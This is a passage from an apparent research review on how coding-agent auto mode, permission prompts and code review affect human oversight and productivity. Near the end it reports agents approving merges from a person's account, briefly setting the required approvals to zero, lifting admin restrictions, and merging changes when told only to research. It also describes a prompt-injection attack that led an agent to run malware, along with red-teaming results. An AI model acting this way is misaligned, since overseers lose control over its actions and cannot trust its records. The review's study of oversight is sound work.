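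Self-selection alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose half of a company's developers open 16 pull requests a month, the other half open 11, and auto mode has no effect on anyone. If 80 percent of the busier half and 20 percent of the others turn it on, its users will average 15 pull requests and everyone else 12, a 25 percent difference. Busy developers have good reason to turn it on, since they see the most prompts. People may also turn on auto mode when they start a large, well-defined job or when a better model comes out, so comparing developers with their own past output would not solve the problem.

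The figure could also be too low an estimate of how much careful approval slows users down. Many Claude Code users had already turned off most of their prompts, so they would gain little speed from auto mode. Someone who had been reading every command might gain much more.

A randomized comparison would give everyone the same model and assign the mode at random. Assigning whole teams would be better than assigning individuals, because if half a team starts opening more pull requests, the other half waits longer for the same reviewers. The researchers would count each team under its assigned mode, even if some members switched back, and track finished work, repairs and incidents for several months. Anthropic's figure covers only the gain from replacing a check. Adding a group of teams with neither prompts nor an automated reviewer would let the researchers separate that gain from the gain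 from removing the check.

Who volunteers could bias such a trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lost confidence in its experiment. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too small. Measurements of the time spent on each task also became unreliable for people who ran several agents at once. Developers who hate prompts would likewise avoid a trial that might force prompts on them. A tool maker can avoid this problem because it controls the default setting. Anthropic could have introduced auto mode to randomly chosen customers a few months before the rest, while leaving everyone free to change the setting. Comparing the early and late customers would then have shown the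 effect of the new default without relying on volunteers.

### More work and more incidents

If dropping checks lets more faults through, some of the time saved will be spent on repairs. The most alarming figures on this come from Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. As teams went from low to high use of AI, completed tasks per developer rose by 33.7 percent and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2 percent. But median review time increased fivefold, more changes went in without review, and incidents per pull request more than tripled. In the tenth of the data that records deployments (new versions put into live use), there were 11.7 percent fewer deployments a week when AI use was high than when it was low.

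Faros sells software that tracks engineering work, so it benefits if managers worry about what they cannot see. Its method is also weak. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Since AI use has been rising, the high quarters will mostly be the recent ones, so the comparison attributes to AI anything else that changed in the meantime, such as staff cuts or a new system for logging incidents. Faros also reported only the measures that had a statistically significant relationship with AI use, which leaves out whatever stayed the same.

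Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects, and found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity, so the cause was probably some wider trend. Without that second group, a simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested that agents caused the change.

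Where the results conflict, Chen and Stratton's study deserves more weight because, unlike Faros's, it has a comparison group. It found no significant change in bug reports per developer, while Faros reports a 54 percent rise in bugs. Both found that review became much slower. Chen and Stratton had no data on incidents, so the tripling of incidents remains concerning, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase, let alone that weaker review did.

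### How large the temptation is

Chen and Stratton's November figures allow a rough estimate for code review. If review were the only reason finished work grew more slowly than pull requests, and nothing the reviewers caught mattered, finished work would have grown by 35.7 percent without review instead of 13.7 percent, which is about 19 percent more output. The company could also move its reviewers back to writing code, but it would have to repair the faults they now catch, and some of the lag surely has other causes. Most companies would benefit substantially from a gain of this size, but it would not decide which of them survive.

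The gain from faster review may grow over time. Chen and Stratton also simulated the years to 2031. Woodruff reports that in their simulation, software output rises by 57.8 percent if review stays at its current pace and by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as quickly as coding does. The second outcome yields about 2.8 times as much software as the first. Reaching it would require review that is faster and still works. Woodruff worries that managers will settle for review that only looks faster, for instance by letting more changes through automatically, since the time to approval falls either way.

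Pull requests became a common measure of output when each one took a person hours or days to prepare. Agents can now open them so easily that the count has become a poor guide to what customers receive. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17 percent in March. Even finished software may earn little. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in four marketplaces since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. A larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

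Dropping a check can therefore raise measured output by a fifth or a quarter but increase sales by much less. The pressure to drop it could still be strong, because companies see pull requests every day but learn only slowly whether the extra software was worth anything.

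## Controlled experiments on racing and on human approval

The productivity studies estimate how much checks reduce productivity, but they don't show whether people give up safety because a rival does, or how much protection a company loses when it drops or automates a check. Experiments can come closer to answering both questions because the researcher controls the situations people face and knows which actions were bad.

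### A race game with paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. The game is a playable version of Han, Pereira and colleagues' model of careful and careless developers. In each round, the two players simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moves a player forward one step, while Unsafe moves them one and a half steps and earns them more that round. The race lasts at least five rounds, and from the fifth onward each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last.

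Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race, but the loser faces no such risk. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time under the 60 percent maximum has a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

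The payoff formulas give the expected earnings, in pence, of players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 118 | 11 | 219 | 122 |
| 60% | 118 | 11 | 97 | 54 |
| 90% | 118 | 11 | 24 | 14 |

At 10 percent, Unsafe gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, so the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do, as it does in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

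Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither held. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but the average shares were 56.4 and 55.8 percent respectively. They also expected players' attitude to risk, measured by an earlier choice among gambles, to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no link. After seeing these results, they added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. That difference is barely significant at the usual threshold, and it is not significant in the regressions, which cover 338 participants and control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The three groups also played in different months, so they may have differed in more than the risk they faced.

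The players at 90 percent did badly for themselves. Two people who always chose Unsafe could expect 14 pence each, compared with £1.18 for mutual caution. The race may have tempted them, but some may have struggled to apply the risk rule, despite passing a comprehension test, or may not have cared much about a pound.

The positive findings come from patterns that Fernández Domingos and Han looked for afterwards. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had just chosen Safe. A difference of that size would raise a 45 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 66 percent.

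The evidence that people take more risk when they fall behind is weaker than the title suggests. If both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each further step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. If the player's own last move had been Unsafe, the relationship disappeared or reversed. In the regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the effects of the rival's move and of race position both narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

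It is also hard to be sure that players were copying their rivals. A rival's last move is partly a reply to what the player did earlier, so two people can seem to copy each other when both are reacting to the same history. Pairing each person with a computer that moved at random would settle this.

A larger gap is that nobody played without a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether, or by how much, competition made people less careful than they would have been alone. Unsafe paid more in every round, so a solitary player might have chosen it often too. The results do suggest that a rival's conduct affects people's choices within a race.

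The stakes were also small. Participants received £2 for taking part and could earn at most £5 more. A setback hurt only the winner, since the game had no customers or bystanders. This could bias the result in either direction. A company that can pass losses to other people has more reason to be careless, but a person who might hurt someone may hold back. Companies also rarely choose between options labelled Safe and Unsafe. They decide whether a change needs a second reviewer, and people in the same company may disagree about whether skipping that review is unsafe.

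### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, the seven models they compared with people chose Unsafe between 17 and 83 percent of the time, depending on the model, while the human players chose it 56 percent of the time. Each model kept to a narrow range of behaviour, whereas people's play covered all eleven patterns the researchers identified.

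Adding rivals did not steadily increase the risk the models took. One small OpenAI model chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time in races with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues' theory usually predicts more danger with more teams, but these races are a poor test of it because adding players also changed the payoffs.

The models' choices in this game depended far more on how the prompt described their role. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, the models' Unsafe rates rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

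The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, which was not among the seven, understood it. The model was correct 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent of the time when updating the state of the race and 17 percent when calculating expected payoffs. Larger models would probably do better. Until someone tests them the same way, these results are a reason not to substitute models for people in race experiments, and they are weak evidence of how companies behave.

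### What people catch at a permission prompt

A company that drops a check loses only what the check would have caught. Anthropic ran the largest experiment on what permission prompts catch. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. The testers approved or refused an agent's commands in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran.

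The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands the reviewer missed, so adding a person as a second check would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to only 89.6 percent.

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when they saw it early in a session, and about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, though Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, people who click quickly may have reached more prompts. Habituation explains only a small part of the failure, because about 83 percent of testers approved the command even when it came early.

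Several features of the design probably made people look worse than they would at work. The code was unfamiliar, nothing in the test environment belonged to the testers, and a mistake would have no consequences for them. A sensible person might approve a destructive command in a disposable environment, but a developer who sees an agent about to delete the company's database has much more reason to stop and read. Testers also knew that somebody was evaluating them on a coding job, which may have encouraged them to keep the work moving.

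The choice of commands may have favored the automated reviewer. Anthropic wrote the reviewer's rules, ran the study and sells the product, and a command the company considers "clearly dangerous" is likely to be one its reviewer was built to block. In an earlier Anthropic test, the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 dangerous actions from employees' real sessions. Some of those actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so people at work do catch some dangerous actions, and the reviewer may have missed some that employees caught.

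The tester study also gives no false-alarm rate. A high detection rate means little without one, because a reviewer that refused everything would catch every dangerous command. The earlier test partly fills this gap, since its reviewer blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts the main conclusion that constant approval requests do not keep people safe. He also points out that the reviewer still missed 11 percent, and he asks for more independent confirmation. His reading seems right. The exact size of the gap depends on an artificial task, but none of the design's flaws would easily explain a detection rate as low as 13.6 percent.

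### When people do better

Other experiments have found much higher detection rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions and let through 94.1 percent of the actions the task required.

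Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and some of the overreach was mild. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which may have been reasonable consent rather than a lapse. Only 21 percent of those asked to approve each action let it post publicly that they were travelling.

For a second group in Yan's experiment, a model screened the actions first. It let eight harmless ones through and sent the other ten to the person, including all seven that overreached. Screening out needless prompts saves time, but these participants blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach, no better than people who saw all 18 prompts. The sessions lasted only about eleven minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up in either group.

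A third group wrote its own rules in advance for actions like spending money or deleting files, choosing whether the assistant could always take them, could never take them, or had to ask first. The group blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. It chose "ask first" for 114 of its 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach it was asked about.

An approval prompt may not contain the information a person needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt shows that the action breaks the user's instruction.

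One experiment tested four displays on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them forbidden. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55.0 percent of the forbidden requests and took a median of 16.3 seconds per decision. When the display showed the original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps, they approved 32.5 percent and took 38.6 seconds. The best display also linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect in plain words. People using it approved 24.2 percent of the forbidden requests and took 33.2 seconds, though its advantage over the full log could be due to chance. They also approved slightly fewer harmless requests than people with the ordinary prompt, 85.8 percent compared with 91.7 percent.

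In three user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people reading an agent's action log missed small errors with large effects. Their redesigned display helped people find errors faster but, as Hossain and colleagues note, also gave them false confidence.

### Complacency, rare failures and time

Research on automation found similar weaknesses long before AI agents. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that people monitor automated systems poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it. Developers who answer prompts while doing other work are in the same position. If the review is right, hiring more experienced people or telling them to pay attention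 will help less than managers might expect.

Reviewers probably do worse when dangerous actions are rare, because people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were forbidden, and 39 percent of the actions in Yan's were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The first two experiments therefore probably overestimate how well human reviewers detect such actions, while Anthropic's study probably underestimates it because the testers had no personal stake. The true detection rate for a developer watching over familiar code is likely to lie somewhere in between.

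AI reviewers, like human ones, may check less when they expect few errors. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers that were apparently AI models checked drafts, 30 percent of which contained a defect. When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewers looked something up in all 40 reviews. When the instructions put the rate at 3 percent, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 percent of the briefs, compared with none under the true rate. An automated reviewer does not tire, but a developer could still weaken it by configuring it to trust a reliable agent.

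Careful reading also takes time that reviewers may not have. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the time each needs and C is the reviewers' total time. If agents produce more and C stays the same, reviewers must skip items or spend less time on each. The paper argues that rushed review becomes more lenient and less reliable.

At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, a developer who receives 220 prompts a day would need about an hour to answer them with the ordinary prompt and about two hours with the best display. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the best display would add roughly 15 hours of review for each additional dangerous action caught, even if people stay as alert as they were in the experiment. Few managers would accept that much extra time for every prompt, but it could be worthwhile for changes to a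 payment system.

These experiments measured how long people took but did not limit their time, so they are indirect evidence about time pressure. A direct test would randomly assign different deadlines and plant faults at a realistic rate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on human oversight more broadly for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. Detection rates from such tasks are best for comparing one form of check with another and are a poor guide to how many dangerous actions people miss in ordinary work.

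### Outside tests of the automated reviewer

Anthropic paid for two outside tests of auto mode. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that it strengthened the reviewer in response, and that the reviewer's miss rate then fell from 12 to 7 percent. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had not seen, so the improvement did not come only from tuning the reviewer to known attacks. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot and gives no figures.

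Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. This is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect, because only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded against those models without a reviewer. The result for OpenAI's Codex is better evidence, because its reviewer cut the success rate by about 70 percent, from 19.03 percent to 5.83 percent. A competitor of OpenAI commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

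Later in August 2026, Willison reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, which Rehberger said worked 80 percent of the time. It tricked the agent into unpacking an archive and then running code that quietly loaded a malicious file from it. In a few runs the agent noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but the automated reviewer blocked the command. A fixed set of 72 scenarios cannot rule out a new attack. An attacker who finds one can use it against every customer whose reviewer works the same way, whereas human reviewers, though less reliable, do not all fail on the same input.

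### When more autonomy cancels the advantage

Taken at face value, the tester study implies that people would let through about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands and the automated reviewer about 11. But an agent that no longer waits for a person does more work and runs for longer, so it may attempt more dangerous commands. If it attempts about eight times as many, the automated reviewer would let through about as many as people would have (8 × 11 = 88).

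An eightfold increase seems unlikely for a developer who keeps giving the agent the same kind of work. If dangerous commands grew only in line with the 25 percent rise in pull requests that Anthropic reports, about 14 would get through instead of 86. The increase could be much larger for a company that starts running many agents overnight on jobs it would never have attempted if someone had to approve each step.

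Repeated attempts could also add to the total. A blocked agent usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user for permission. But if it made three dangerous attempts at the same goal without asking, and each had an independent 11 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one got through would be about 30 percent.

The break-even point also depends heavily on how good the human check was. The next table shows the increase in dangerous commands that would cancel the reviewer's advantage at each experiment's miss rate. The comparison is only approximate because the tasks differed.

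| Human check being replaced | If the reviewer misses 11% | If the reviewer misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, who missed 86% | 7.8 times | 5.1 times |
| Yan's participants approving every action, who missed 40% | 3.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Hossain and colleagues' best display, where people missed 24% | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

The automated reviewer is an improvement under almost any plausible assumption for someone who was approving prompts without reading them. But it could leave someone who read carefully and had the right information worse off if the agent's activity increased moderately. The table covers only the number of commands, not the damage each one does, which could also change if an agent runs for hours before anyone looks.

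Data from real sessions would be better evidence than this arithmetic. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Because these are shares of flagged sessions, the rates across all sessions would be equal if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Users also chose their own mode, and may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

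Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. But by 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, so even a developer who used to read each command has to switch back to manual approval to keep doing so.

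## Usage records: what people still check

Usage records show which checks people keep doing in ordinary work, while experiments measure what people catch when a researcher plants a fault. Tool makers log which prompts their users approve, and GitHub's public history shows which accounts reviewed each change, but neither record shows how carefully anyone read the prompt or the change.

### Permission prompts

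Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed account of how people supervise a coding agent. It covers interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Among users with fewer than 50 previous sessions, about 20 percent of sessions ran on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, over 40 percent did.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with about ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

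Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, instead emphasized that experienced users give agents far more freedom but step in only slightly more often.

The averages don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the ones who interrupt. The move to auto-approve could explain the whole rise in interruptions, from 5 to 9 percent of turns, only if people interrupted about 21 percent of turns on auto-approve and 1 percent with manual approval. This assumes that the interruption rate depends only on the mode and that sessions in both modes have the same number of turns. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more in both modes, perhaps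 because, as Anthropic suggests, they take on harder tasks.

Interruptions are also an unreliable sign that people are checking for safety. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 of them by reason. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five reasons listed, but the list is incomplete and some corrections may have had that purpose. An agent can also delete a folder before anyone interrupts it, whereas a permission prompt holds the command back.

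The rise in auto-approve has causes other than growing trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise came from people finding the setting they preferred. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

Anthropic also examined agents outside Claude Code that other companies run on its models. People seem to be less involved in these agents' complex tasks, with some form of human involvement in 67 percent of actions, compared with 87 percent on the simplest tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 percent of actions looked irreversible, which makes it more reasonable to supervise agents after the fact, though at that rate an agent would still take about eight such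 actions in every 1,000.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic post had put the figure at 93 percent. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because an attentive person would also approve 97 of every 100 prompts if those 97 were for harmless, useful commands. The rate doesn't show whether the prompts users don't approve include the dangerous ones. The experiment with paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, is a better reason for concern.

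People object more often when Claude Code asks them about something larger. They reject 39 percent of the plans it presents before starting work. Anthropic sees this contrast as further evidence that people approve prompts by reflex. But people can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, while a request to run the tests usually has one sensible answer. Still, the contrast suggests that people will read and refuse when a decision seems worth their time, which is an argument for asking them fewer and more important questions.

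Many users have arranged not to see most prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking. About 5 percent allowed any command. Another 43 percent had rules such as one allowing any Python program. Such a rule offers little more protection than allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. The share of users with rules of their own was growing by about one percentage point a week.

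Anthropic also reports that 62 percent of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. That figure includes both people who work without prompts every day and people who once turned off a harmless prompt. The clearest evidence that users remove checks is that 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run inside a sandbox, where skipping the prompts is less dangerous.

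### How auto mode became the default

Anthropic first offered auto mode mainly to people who were bypassing the prompts, to restore some protection without the interruptions. On 7 August 2026 it announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Companies on the Enterprise plan, and those using Claude Code through a cloud provider, kept the old default at first so their administrators could review the change. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer's extra computing. In October it announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

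Auto mode affects oversight differently for different users. It ignores the broadest personal rules, so a Python program that used to run unchecked under such a rule now goes to the automated reviewer. The new default automatically switched people to auto mode if they had never chosen a setting, including any who were reading their prompts. The least protected users, who had chosen bypass mode as their own default, kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch.

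More people probably gained protection than lost it, since nearly half had broad rules and few of the others probably read every prompt. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, which adopted auto mode because its engineers found the prompts tiresome and were tempted to bypass them. About 10 percent of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included at least one blocked action.

The new default also makes later records harder to interpret. A rise since August in the share of sessions without human approval could reflect only Anthropic's decision, not greater trust in the agent.

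### Reviewers who approve more and comment less

Open-source projects review much of their code in public, so researchers can follow the same reviewers over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects between January and July 2025. They split each person's reviews at the midpoint and found that approvals rose from 30.1 percent of the earlier reviews to 36.8 percent of the later ones.

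Comments on specific lines of code fell 22 percent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. About 52 percent of reviewers became more approving, 28 percent became less approving, and the rest stayed the same.

Approval of agents' changes rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

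Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because people whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers mostly comment on what they want changed. If agents wrote better code, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers read just as carefully. The rise of 6.7 percentage points means about one more change in 15 was good enough to approve. The agents were updated during 2025, so an improvement of that size is quite possible.

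One argument against this explanation is that a reviewer's own experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did. If the agents had improved for everyone, the date should have mattered more. But people who work with an agent for months may also learn to give it clearer tasks, which would improve the code they review regardless of the date.

In September, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested the habituation idea further on the same reviews. If people were approving by reflex, their comments should have become more repetitive, less technical and less useful before approvals rose. Instead, four measures of the comments' language showed no steady decline, and the average comment stayed at about 17.5 words. The amount of technical detail shifted after approval rates changed.

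Reviewers were leaving fewer comments, but their comments were as long and specific as before. That pattern would fit reviewers who were finding fewer problems at least as well as reviewers who had stopped looking. Yu and colleagues found that individual reviewers' comments changed over time, but the direction differed from person to person. The rise in approvals appeared again, as expected since the data were the same, and it was small. Yu and colleagues could not rule out better code as the cause.

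### How many agent changes a person reviews

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied the histories of 2,860 public GitHub projects that had accepted work from both people and agents. In mid-2025, over 50 percent of the agent-written changes that these projects merged had no recorded human review. By February 2026, the share had fallen to about 12 percent, slightly below the rate for human-written changes, which had stayed near 14 percent throughout.

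The median time to merge an agent-written change rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours by early 2026. Human-written changes still took longer, about eight hours.

A minority of projects accounted for most of the early unreviewed merges. The median project reviewed nearly all its agent-written changes in every month. But in May 2025, 34 percent of projects with agent-written changes merged all of them without review, compared with 13 percent in February 2026. If more cautious projects adopted agents later, some of this drop may have occurred even if no project changed its habits.

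The trend in independent review is much less clear. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged changes by who took part in the discussion. The next table shows averages across projects for the whole period, so its share of changes with no human review is higher than the share by February 2026.

| People involved in the review | Agent-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
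| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Independent reviewers looked at 48.0 percent of human-written changes. The share for agent-written changes depends on who counts as the author. If the author is the person who ran the agent, the share is 25.4 percent, about half the rate for human-written changes. If the author is the agent, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and the share is 65.5 percent, over a third higher than the rate for human-written changes.

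Neither definition is quite right. People who give an agent a task and then check its code did not write that code and may well notice its mistakes. But because they chose the task, they can share the agent's misunderstanding of what was needed, and they usually want the job finished. The stricter definition seems better for a check meant to provide a second opinion, and GitHub uses it in the approval rule for its own agent.

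Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report less human review in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, 61.4 percent had no recorded review. AI tools alone reviewed 58.8 percent of the rest, so a person visibly took part in only 15.9 percent of the total. The difference from Agarwal's later figures is smaller than it looks, because Duma and colleagues used the same collection of 2025 pull requests as Yu and colleagues, which comes from the period when agents' work most often went unreviewed. They also counted a change as unreviewed if nobody commented on it, so they missed maintainers who read the code and merged it without commenting.

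The gap in human participation nearly disappeared when agents' and people's changes were compared within the same projects. A person took part in 30.1 percent of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8 percent of the human-written ones. But about 26 percent of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2 percent on human-written changes. Such a comment counts as human participation even if the person never judged whether the change was a good idea.

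### Records from companies

Faros AI found the opposite trend inside companies. As teams went from low to high AI use, changes merged without review by a person or an AI tool rose by 31.3 percent. Faros does not give the starting level. If 10 percent of changes went unreviewed before, a 31.3 percent rise in that share would bring it to about 13 percent. If the figure instead refers to the number of unreviewed changes, the share would rise to only about 11.3 percent, because merged pull requests per developer also rose by 16.2 percent.

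Faros's method is too weak to show that AI caused the rise, as with its figures on incidents. Faros also measured a different kind of code change than Agarwal and colleagues did. Agents had opened under 1 percent of the pull requests in its data on their own, so people submitted most of them, often with AI help. AI tools reviewed 25 percent of the pull requests, up from none in Faros's earlier data. Faros counts a change as reviewed if an AI tool commented on it, so purely human review may have fallen by more than its figure implies.

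Chen and Stratton's finding that companies spend more labour on review is consistent with this. A team can review for more hours and still let more changes through unread if agents and their users produce code faster than the team adds review time.

Another difficulty is that an approval recorded as human may not come from a human, as one startup's own records show. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London company that makes credit-analysis software, where Manji is technical lead and works with two other engineers. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protected their confidential documents, so it was preparing for SOC 2, an outside audit of its controls. As part of the evidence for the audit, it decided to require someone other than the author to approve each change to the main code.

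All 263 merges into the main code from 3 to 16 October 2026 met that rule, excluding routine bot updates. Manji then compared GitHub's records with saved transcripts of the agents' sessions. For 71 of the merges, or 27 percent, the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also showed signs of an agent's work. Manji had made some of these approval decisions personally and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which.

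The agents were working as intended. They used employees' accounts, so GitHub recorded their approvals as one colleague approving another's work. The two engineers' accounts approved the other 192 merges, but agents helped with those reviews too. One engineer explained that agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, while the engineer checked their findings and made the decision. When Manji asked whether they read and understood every changed line, one engineer answered 3 out of 5 and the other answered 4.

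The approval records also left out any conditions the reviewer had set. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged before anyone fixed it.

Agents had also turned the rule off before it was firmly in place. On 29 September, an agent used a script to reduce the number of required approvals to zero, merge one change and restore the requirement ten seconds later. Starting the next day, during an emergency security repair, agents repeatedly lifted the restrictions on administrators and put them back after each merge. They could do this because the account they used to approve changes could also alter the rules. Written instructions did little to stop them. In August, an agent that Manji had told only to do research merged two changes.

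The case covers one very small company, so it cannot show how common the practice is. Manji also chose which incidents to report, and the two engineers were answering questions from their own manager. Still, studies that count reviews by account would record an agent's approval as a person's whenever the agent used that person's login. If many developers let agents do this, Agarwal and colleagues' figures overstate how much human review has recovered.

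### How the findings fit together

Yu et al. and Agarwal et al. seem to disagree about whether oversight is getting weaker because they measured different things. Coverage is the share of changes that somebody reviews, and attention determines how much each review catches, so either can rise while the other falls.

Suppose a project reviews half of its agents' changes, and each review has a 50 percent chance of catching a fault. The project catches 25 percent of faults. If it then reviews 88 percent of changes, as Agarwal's projects did by February 2026, it catches 44 percent. If the detection rate also falls by 22 percent, as comments did in Yu's data, each review has a 39 percent chance of catching a fault, and the project still catches about 34 percent of them. The detection rate would have to fall to about 28 percent to cancel the benefit of reviewing more changes. The two studies cover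 different projects and months, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that projects could catch more faults even if reviewers became less attentive.

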